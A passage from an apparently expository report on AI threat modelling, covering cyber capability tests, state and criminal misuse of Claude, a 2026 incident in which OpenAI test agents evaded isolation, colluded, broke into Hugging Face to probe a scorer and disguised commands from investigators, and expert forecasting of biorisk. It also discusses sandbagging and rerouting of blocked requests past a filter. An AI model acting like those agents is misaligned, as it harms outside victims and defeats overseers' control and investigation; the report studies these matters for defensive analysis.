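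The figures are weaker evidence about losses because they count reported attacks, and so would not show whether the same number of emails had begun to fool more people. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried their approach on their own test of 100 requests for help with small technical tasks that an intruder might need. They worded the requests neutrally, as a real attacker might. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of the requests, and their answers were correct between 33% and 55% of the time. The researchers judged the risk moderate, because the help saved an attacker some time but did not allow many more attacks or enable a complete novice to carry one out.

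They based that judgement on their reasoning about attackers, which they did not test, and the models are long out of date. But their distinction still applies to the newest results. Zero Energy shows that a model can take over a certain kind of network for the price of a cheap flight, but not how many criminals could obtain such a model without its safeguards or which companies they would attack.

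Lukošiūtė and Swanda also answer the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so testers should track many of them as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection has grown stronger since they wrote. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. If specialists can misjudge their own test by that much, it seems unwise to stop testing an ability because attackers do not seem interested in it yet.

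### When a test underestimates the model

A failed test may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's ability. To compare models over time, AISI limits each of its short hacking tasks to 2.5 million *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without it, the model solved the sixth every time too, so the limit had caused its failures on that task.

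The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to test versions of a model that have fewer restrictions and some extra training in the ability of concern. They should also match their effort to what the relevant attacker could manage. A state could retrain a stolen model, while a petty fraudster will probably try a few prompts copied from a website. Since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, the Forum suggests leaving a safety margin and giving each result an expiry date.

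Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much the effort matters. Suppose that, before a test, an analyst thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it does not. If the testers would overlook a real ability 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 23%.

If they would overlook it only 5% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%, even though both teams could report the same score of zero.

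Very high scores cause a different problem. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-form tasks every time, even with the token limit. Such a test is *saturated*: it can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even more capable one, so its scores may stay flat while models improve. It still establishes a minimum level of capability, but it can't show that a model falls short of a danger level. Replacing a saturated test takes time, and a new one may not last, as Zero Energy was beaten the first time it was used.

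A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. It could deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Recognising the test could also raise its score, since a model that identifies a typical hacking puzzle can assume that a solution exists and keep looking. Zero Energy has no planted route, which reduces this advantage.

The Forum recommends checking whether a low score reflects sandbagging or refusal, and comparing several kinds of test on the same model. A model that fails an easy task but solves a harder one of the same type should be investigated further. These checks would catch clumsy sandbagging more easily than consistent underperformance. Tests can also lead to real incidents, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026 and during a comparison of two of AISI's own ranges. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which limits that danger but makes the test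 less realistic, since a real attacker would be online.

### What a single test can settle

None of this makes a narrow test worthless. If a scenario can't succeed without a certain step, and neither the attacker nor the model can perform it, the scenario fails however good the model is at everything else. One well-chosen test can then be worth more than a hundred general ones. For a failure to rule a scenario out, several conditions have to hold:

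- *The step is necessary.* The Forum gives the example of a model that cannot think up new biological threats but could still help with a known one. Failing a test of new ideas would not clear it.
- *The test is no harder than the real step.* A model that cannot get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through the same network with guards.
- *The testers tried at least as hard as the attacker would,* with similar tools and at least as large a budget.
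- *The attacker cannot fill the gap in another way,* for example with a second model, a hired expert or their own skill.
- *The result is recent,* and nobody has since given the model better tools.

A model's success in a test supports a scenario only if the test is at least as hard as the real step, an attacker could get the model in the state the testers used, and the result is compared with attempts made without the model. Even then, the success confirms only that step.

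The Last Ones was therefore more useful for showing that models lacked a capability than for showing that they had it. When no model could finish it, the absence of defenders strengthened the case that models could not attack a similar but better guarded company alone. After Mythos Preview finished it, that absence made it harder to conclude that the model could attack such a company, because the real task might be harder. Zero Energy supports a stronger claim about capability, that some models can take over a hardened network from a position inside it when nobody responds.

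GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are evidence against a scenario in which a criminal with the same budget leaves Sol to attack such a network alone. They are much weaker evidence about a skilled intruder who helps the model when it gets stuck, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

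## Observation: recorded misuse and incidents

An experiment can show that a model is able to copy a supplier file, but not that any criminal has used a model to do it. For evidence of actual misuse, analysts depend on AI developers, who can see what people ask their models to do, and on victims and security companies, who find traces of attacks. Public reports often give the number of targets, sometimes the number of successes, and rarely the loss, so they seldom contain enough information to estimate an expected loss.

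### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic described the case two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

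The operators built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to many copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They divided the work with Claude roughly as follows:

| Phase | Claude | The operators |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and talked Claude into taking part |
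| Reconnaissance | Mapped several organisations' networks in parallel | Almost nothing |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, then wrote and tested attack code | Approved the move to an active attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tried them on other systems | Authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
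| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Probably passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. If the operators' time had limited the number of attacks, cutting their share of the work to 10–20% would let the same staff run five to ten times as many. But Anthropic had no record of how the group worked before it used Claude, so nobody outside the group can tell whether time was the limit.

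The success rate, a handful of break-ins among 30 well-resourced targets, is also hard to interpret because the group's own hackers might have managed more, or far fewer. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to spend time checking its results. In 2025, Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they are a weak reason for reassurance now because newer models may make fewer of them.

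The group relied mostly on free, widely available hacking tools and wrote its own code mainly to connect them to Claude. This suggests that other groups could copy the method fairly easily.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic reported that others had since adopted it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are some of them:

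| Actor | What AI did | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ran phishing campaigns, sorted stolen data, and rebuilt malicious software when security products detected it | Chose each target and adjusted the automated workflows | Stolen mail from at least eight organisations |
| Criminals linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters | Searched for passwords, explored systems and copied data | Set general goals and demanded ransoms | In one case, data from about 200 customers of a single software provider |
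| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | Developed the tools and took over in some break-ins | About 50 targets and several break-ins |
| One French-speaking political activist | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped write attack software | Chose the targets and published stolen data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
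| Chinese dating-app company | Posed as more than 4,700 people | Took video calls and followed users on social media | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

In all the cyber operations, people kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from it. Anthropic also found that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an operation is, and mainly affects how many operations a group can run.

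Most of the attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and phishing. Some actors found new software flaws, but Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of technique. In an attack tree, AI help of this kind would make many of the leaves take less effort without adding a new branch. Small targets that were not worth a hacker's time could then become profitable.

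In the dating-app case, live video calls remained a bottleneck. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or roughly 94 per user. But it could not appear on the calls, so the company hired real people and mixed them in with the invented ones, about one for every three. An analyst could treat this hiring as an indicator, because if companies like this one stopped hiring people for video calls, AI might have taken over that step too. Anthropic does not say how much money the users lost.

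The main obstacle for political influence operations seems to be finding an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but hardly anybody responded to them. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached far more people because a local FM radio station broadcast its material. On a six-category scale of reach, Anthropic placed the French agency's operation in the second category and the Russian one in the fourth. A test of how persuasively a model writes would not have predicted this difference.

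The five biological cases involve working scientists, some with links to military or state institutions, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked requests about making a virus more transmissible, and the platform the researchers used to access Claude began sending such requests to other companies' models. In another, a virologist got help only from older, weaker models, which Anthropic judges to have been mostly clerical help. The filter did little to hinder two projects on toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons.

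### How outsiders received the accounts

Journalists mostly passed on what Anthropic had said. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) repeated the 80–90% estimate for GTG-1002, drawing on Anthropic's report and Wall Street Journal reporting. AI CERTs, a certification company, noted that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation.

The September 2026 report had a similar reception. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* attributed the claims to the company. CyberScoop led with the conclusion that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Details can also change as a story spreads. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese-speaking group's system had produced more than a dozen *possible* unknown flaws in a month. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*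 dropped the word "possible" and said the agents had discovered more than a dozen flaws, so an analyst who took the number from the newspaper would overestimate what the evidence supports.

Some of the cases have outside support. According to Anthropic, Microsoft described in July 2026 how the Russian group stole data through hotel networks, and the research project All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the radio operation. The Straits Times reports that the security company Check Point investigated an attacker who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million records. These findings make it more credible that such operations took place, but they are weaker evidence for Anthropic's estimates of how much of the work Claude did, which rest on logs that outsiders cannot examine.

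Anthropic also has an interest in how these cases are seen. It promotes Claude as a tool for defending against such attacks, and part of the September report accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. But a company gains little by inventing cases where its product helps spies. It seems reasonable to accept the basic facts of each case and treat the estimates of uplift as informed opinion.

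### July 2026: agents as the intruders

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, some of them broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked for an intrusion. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

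Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a less persistent model, accounted for roughly 5%.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. Early accounts were partly wrong about the motive. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in late July that the agents had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

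The correction matters for planning safeguards, because a developer relying on the first account might have decided to hide the answers better, which would not have stopped these agents. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach describes how several of the organisations revised their accounts, and argues that dated corrections are useful because they preserve what each organisation knew at the time.

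### Which assumptions failed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lets readers list the assumptions behind the test and compare them with what happened.

OpenAI had switched off internet access for the agents, but they could still use an internal service that was connected to the internet. An assessor who listed only the agents' own permissions would have recorded that they had no internet access. A list of affordances therefore has to include whatever the connected services can do.

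The isolation between agents failed in a similar way, because they all shared that service. Each agent was supposed to work alone, so an assessor might have estimated the danger from the ability of one agent. Instead, the agents divided up the work, shared discoveries and, according to Wijk and colleagues, reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Running more copies at once increased what the agents could do, although it had seemed to affect only cost and speed.

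OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them used the message board. Testers who watched a few agents one at a time could easily have missed the behaviour, especially because many agents joined only after coming across messages from others.

The test also gave agents no good way to stop. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which may have made the agents more inclined to probe them during this test. A threat model that covers only the finished system would leave out this possible cause.

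The staff also did not respond in time. An internal team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation either. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who handled it did not know about the message board. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

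### What the assessors changed

OpenAI says it is isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and using much more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning. It has also introduced stricter alignment requirements throughout development. Isolation and internet restrictions reduce a model's opportunities, while the alignment requirements are meant to make it less likely to use them. Both approaches are probably necessary. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

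OpenAI also used what it learned to make its monitoring better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. This should help catch similar behaviour if it happens again, but is less certain to catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

Another change was the use of outside investigators, though with limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the events in training and the later compromise of its own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent under investigation had disguised at least one of its commands. The disguises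 they saw were small in scale, but they show that an AI system can tamper with the evidence used to investigate it.

Agents built by Anthropic, Meta and Google, as well as OpenAI, broke into hundreds of outside company and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. This figure counts systems, so it does not show how many separate incidents there were. Because four developers were involved, one company's carelessness cannot fully explain the break-ins.

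### Scenarios compared with events

Published frameworks had anticipated all the elements of the July incident, but in separate documents. OpenAI had described a model that bypasses its sandbox, Shanghai AI Laboratory had listed collusion between agents, and the European Commission had counted AI models among possible insider threats.

The July incident only partly matches OpenAI's own scenario. The scenario's concern was that the company could lose its ability to track other risks, but in July the agents also damaged another company. Much of their power came from working together, which a scenario about one model's hacking skill and autonomy does not capture. The incident also shows a problem with any framework based on thresholds. A developer tests a model to decide which safeguards it needs, so safeguards that depend on the result cannot protect anyone during the test. Here the model caused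 harm during the test, when OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards.

Some misuse cases fit existing scenarios better than others. Many developers define their cyber risk thresholds by whether a model helps unskilled attackers or enables attacks that need no human involvement. GTG-1002 was a professional group whose operators still approved the main steps, so its campaign could have fallen outside both descriptions even though Claude did most of the work. A threshold based on how little human time an attack requires would have fit the campaign better.

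In biology, safeguards and trials have concentrated on novices, but the people in Anthropic's five cases were trained scientists with laboratories and institutional support. This suggests that a threat model also needs an actor who already has the practical skills and can give an innocent reason for every request. The cases don't show that novices are harmless, because a novice who openly asks for a weapon will probably be refused and never become a case study.

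Comparing old scenarios with later incidents can make the scenarios look more accurate than they were. If analysts publish enough broad scenarios, some will resemble whatever happens next. A fairer test would score each scenario on details such as the actor, target, steps and size of the harm. It would also count the scenarios that have not come true and the incidents that matched no scenario.

### Who gets caught, and who decides what to publish

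Anthropic has also analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to write malicious software. The figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the share among all criminals who use AI may differ.

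Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 accounts use a model to write malicious software and another 600 misuse it in other ways. If the developer catches and bans 60% of the first group but 30% of the second, malicious software will make up 360 of the 540 recorded cases, or 67%, although it was half of the misuse. A request for harmful code is probably easier to recognise than a request for a polite email about new bank details, so frauds like the forged invoice may be especially underrepresented.

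Detection also depends on the attacker's skill. Anthropic points out that users who openly state bad intentions are often unsophisticated, since careful ones hide their purpose. Some of the most capable actors may therefore be missing from the record.

Developers then choose which detected cases to publish. Anthropic says its September report covers its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Such a selection helps show what is possible but is a poor basis for estimating what is common. By contrast, when Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

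When someone runs a model on their own computer, no developer has logs of how it is used. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed by the Harvard Gazette, expects most of the serious threats to come from such open-weight models and from poorly protected closed ones. If he is right, developers' reports cover the most worrying misuse least well.

Legal reporting duties may also leave gaps. The Next Web notes that Europe's rules might not cover the internal model that did most of the work in July.

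### Which part of an attack was due to AI

Even a well-documented case may not show what AI contributed. A bookkeeper who receives a forged invoice can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The model's developer can see the model writing the invoice, but usually can't see whether anyone paid it. Anthropic says that it can't observe an influence operation once it goes live, and that in the GTG-1002 case it could see only the use of Claude.

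Many of the actors made their activity harder to trace. A dating-app company used models from several providers, each for a different job. A French-speaking activist used stolen access keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Anthropic no longer considers a sophisticated attack a reliable sign of a well-funded group, though investigators used to treat it as one.

Anthropic measures uplift by speed, scale and depth, and compares each operation with what it believes the same people could have done without AI. Nobody observed that alternative, so the comparison relies on judgement. It could be quite accurate for the activist, since one person rarely attacks 42 organisations at once, but less accurate for a state agency with a large staff.

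The comparison will get harder as AI use becomes ordinary. If 5 of 100 criminal groups use AI, an analyst can compare them with the other 95. Once 95 groups use it, the remaining 5 are likely to be unusual in other ways, perhaps very cautious or very poor. Differences between users and non-users would then reflect those traits as well as the effect of AI. Records from before AI became common would help, but defences and targets have changed since then.

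### What incident databases contain

Databases collect scattered reports so that analysts can find cases by actor or date, but their entries are often thin. Malpedia, a library of threats run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 with its date, its author, the name of the group and links to related articles. A fuller entry in another collection, *GTG-1002*, describes the targets and the division of work, but takes its central claim from Anthropic's disclosure. Someone who found both entries might mistake them for independent confirmation of the campaign.

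Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository mixes potential and observed risks and contains many overlapping entries. The number of entries on a harm therefore does not show how often that harm occurs.

A record that could fill in a threat model would need several more fields:

- how many times the attacker tried, including the failures
- which steps AI performed, and how investigators know
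- what the attacker could have done without it
- how much the victims lost
- who checked the account, and whether anyone has corrected it

Developers hold some of the information about misuse, and banks, police and victims hold the rest. Failed attempts are perhaps the most important omission from the records, since without them nobody can calculate how often an attempt succeeds.

### Events that have never happened

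The worst scenarios may have no incidents to record. Casper says there has been no major biological or chemical terrorism incident involving AI, where "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But he mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted models about making harmful substances such as ricin.

A quiet record provides some evidence, but less than one might expect. Suppose that such attacks happen at random at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is

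*e*^(−*rt*).

If attacks happened at an average rate of one a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. Three years without an attack therefore puts the usual statistical upper limit at about one a year, which is little reassurance for an event of this size. If a new model changed attackers' capabilities six months ago, only the months since then are relevant, and the limit rises to about six a year. Analysts have other reasons to think the true rate is far lower, such as the rarity of biological attacks before AI, but the years without an attack since AI arrived add little further evidence.

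Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence, but only if someone reports them. In June 2026, OpenAI's systems already contained traces of agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages. No public database could have included these incidents because OpenAI had not yet disclosed them.

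## Expert judgement: forecasts, workshops and scenario exercises

A threat model of biological attacks needs an estimate of how many people would release a deadly virus if a language model helped them make one. Nobody can run a trial to find out, and past cases are too rare to base an estimate on. If analysts leave the estimate blank, each reader will make their own guess. Analysts therefore ask experts in the field, and record whom they asked and what reasons the experts gave. SaferAI did this for its models of cyberattacks, partly using language models in place of experts.

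Expert opinions given without any such procedure are hard to use. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) looks at the fashion for stating a single probability of disaster from AI. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Neither figure is broken down into steps that others could check.

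Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, remedies vague predictions by requiring the forecaster to name an objective measure and a deadline. "AI will make fraud worse" might become "British firms will report losing more than £500 million to forged supplier emails in 2028", which somebody can check in 2029. Harford points out that waiting for the deadline is a less satisfactory way to test a prediction of human extinction.

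### How a Delphi procedure works

Researchers at RAND developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s as a way to question a group of experts without putting them in a room together. Suppose an analyst wants to know how many criminal groups in one country would take up supplier fraud within a year if a free program could imitate any supplier's voice. No test could measure this, and no record of it exists yet.

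Before the first round, a facilitator writes the question so that everyone understands it in the same way, including what counts as a group and when the year starts. In round one, five experts answer alone and give their reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone the answers and reasons without names. In round two, the experts revise their answers or defend them, and the facilitator asks those far from the middle to explain what the others may have missed. Further rounds follow until the answers stop moving much. With invented figures:

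| Round | The five answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 50, 80, 400 | 50 |
| 2 | 40, 80, 100, 120, 300 | 100 |
| 3 | 60, 90, 100, 120, 250 | 100 |

The expert who estimated 400 used to investigate fraud for a bank. She explained that groups already running fake calls about loans have the staff, phone numbers and bank accounts they would need. Without this explanation, her estimate would have looked like a mistake. After hearing it, the other experts raised their own estimates, which doubled the median.

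In an ordinary meeting, the first number said aloud tends to pull the others towards it, junior people defer to senior ones, and people are reluctant to abandon positions they have taken publicly. Anonymous written answers reduce these pressures, but they do much less about errors that the experts share, for instance because they have all read the same reports. Experts can also drift towards the median simply because it is the median, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the answer is right.

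### What experts forecast about AI and epidemics

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a large study of this kind of judgement. Its summary of the results, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity took part. Of these, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Another 22 participants were *superforecasters*, people who had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

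The researchers asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change under 13 scenarios about what language models could do, and under various safeguards. These are some of the median expert's answers:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
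| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards included measures against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and a legal duty for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts were also asked to assume that the most capable models stayed closed. Under these conditions, they forecast that nearly nine tenths of the increase over the baseline would disappear. Nobody had yet applied these measures together, so the forecast mainly shows where the experts thought the bottlenecks were.

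The median expert gave a slightly lower risk to a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza virus than to one in which a model does well on a test, even though the first seems more dangerous. This ordering may be justified, since a model that matches top virologists could help people with worse pathogens than influenza. Or the experts may have been able to judge whether a world was more dangerous than today's, but not much more than that.

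Most expert participants did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. Working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also developed a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

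The condition has been met, so the study, taken literally, implies a 1.5% risk in 2028. But when the institute surveyed another 77 people some time after o3's result, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Some respondents may not have known about o3, and others may have decided that the test mattered less than the earlier experts had supposed. Conditional questions could also exaggerate effects, since they direct people's attention to one factor and implicitly encourage them to change their forecasts.

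### Forecasts checked against a trial

The second survey is described by its organisers, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It had an unusual advantage, because the respondents first had to predict something with a known answer. This was the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in 2025, where novices attempted the work of making a virus with or without language models. These are the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the three core tasks:

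| Respondents | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, so it would be rash to drop virologists from future panels.

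In the first study, experts expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match the best virologists on a written test. In the second, they expected models to help novices in the lab far more than the trial could detect. Adjusting every expert forecast in the same direction can't correct both errors.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, having seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell modestly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The answers also moved much closer together. The exercise resembled a Delphi round, but the respondents saw the new evidence and each other's forecasts at the same time, so nobody can tell which made their answers converge.

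The forecasts started far apart, with the middle half in the first survey ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Quoting only the 0.3% leaves out this spread.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the result of a future trial would affect their estimates of outbreak risk. If 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, against 5% without, the median respondent would put the risk at 0.7%. So these forecasters think that a fivefold gain in novices' success at the core tasks would roughly double the risk. This estimate is useful for a threat model because it connects a result that experimenters can measure to the risk of an outbreak, and because the respondents gave it before anyone had run the trial.

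### Catastrophes written for underwriters

Forecasters can only answer questions that someone thinks to ask. According to Jackson and colleagues, people who write scenarios of AI catastrophe have the opposite problem, because their scenarios have become more sophisticated but they have few methods for estimating how likely each scenario is or comparing the scenarios' importance.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose joining the two kinds of work. They start from what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has. New technology makes this assumption especially unsafe. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* notes that television let terrorists create a spectacle and digital networks later gave them global reach, and a list of earlier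 attacks would have been a poor guide to either change.

The proposal is modelled on an exercise that American insurers already do. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, they receive descriptions of fictional attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Each insurer then estimates what it would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The scenario has to be this specific because the insurer needs to know which of its customers are downwind.

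For AI, Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a repeating loop:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters keep track of real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events.
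5. It publishes the story and the new figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

Each catastrophe contributes its yearly frequency times its average loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare the total with the estimate of an analyst who does no organised speculation but notices each imagined risk with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is off by

(π − 1) × frequency × average loss.

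Suppose a power grid failure happens once in 100 years and costs $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it will underestimate the yearly loss by $70 million on average. If the other analyst gradually learns to notice more, the gain from speculation is largest in the early rounds.

The formula is a weaker argument than it seems, because it measures the other analyst against the speculators' own figure. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these errors average out. If underwriters tend to overrate dramatic stories, every new story would add to the error. The model also leaves out harms that build up slowly, as its designers acknowledge.

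The Atlanta exercise adds information that an analyst could not look up, because each insurer knows which buildings and workers it covers. A story about AI might draw out similar private knowledge from power companies or hospitals. Carpenter and colleagues also want the stories to include the points where someone could have prevented the catastrophe, which would give a developer something to act on besides a price.

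### A pre-mortem and a role-play

In a *pre-mortem*, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) use this method in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* to examine which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that depends on AI. The study, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

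The attention to distributors is useful because most threat models concentrate on the developer and the attacker. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that anyone can find about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that other users have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. Removing a model's safeguards this way costs a few thousand dollars at most. An analyst who considers only what the developer's model refuses could miss these altered copies.

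Casper also gave some forecasts that people can check. He says open-weight models stay about six months behind the leading closed ones, so one with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might appear by around Christmas 2026. His remark that "something's eventually going to happen" is much weaker, because no period without an incident could refute it. Predictions about how the first attack will occur can fail, but only after an attack, and there will be only one first attack to score them on. Whether or not those predictions are right, he hopes the pre-mortem will make the discussion after any attack faster and better informed.

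Participants in a *tabletop exercise* take roles in a scenario and decide what to do. In a RAND exercise that Mouton, Lucas and Guest reported in 2024, teams of researchers played hostile non-state groups planning a biological attack. According to Carpenter and colleagues, a language model made little difference to what the teams could achieve.

The exercise showed what people did with a model's answers when they had to turn them into a plan. That is a harder test of whether the help is useful than a desk analyst's list of the questions a model would answer for an attacker. The evidence is now old and comes from much weaker models, and the exercise tested only the planning of an attack, not carrying one out. Carpenter and colleagues also ask whether the same teams would have settled on a deadlier weapon with more time, or found other ways to use a model to cause harm. Teams given a scenario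 by the organisers have little reason to look for a different one.

### Why a good story is dangerous

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely even as it makes it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this in 1983 as the *conjunction fallacy*. They asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break in relations for any reason must be at least as likely as one that follows an invasion.

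The arithmetic punishes detail quickly. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

A reader who finds each step plausible will probably come away with a higher figure than that.

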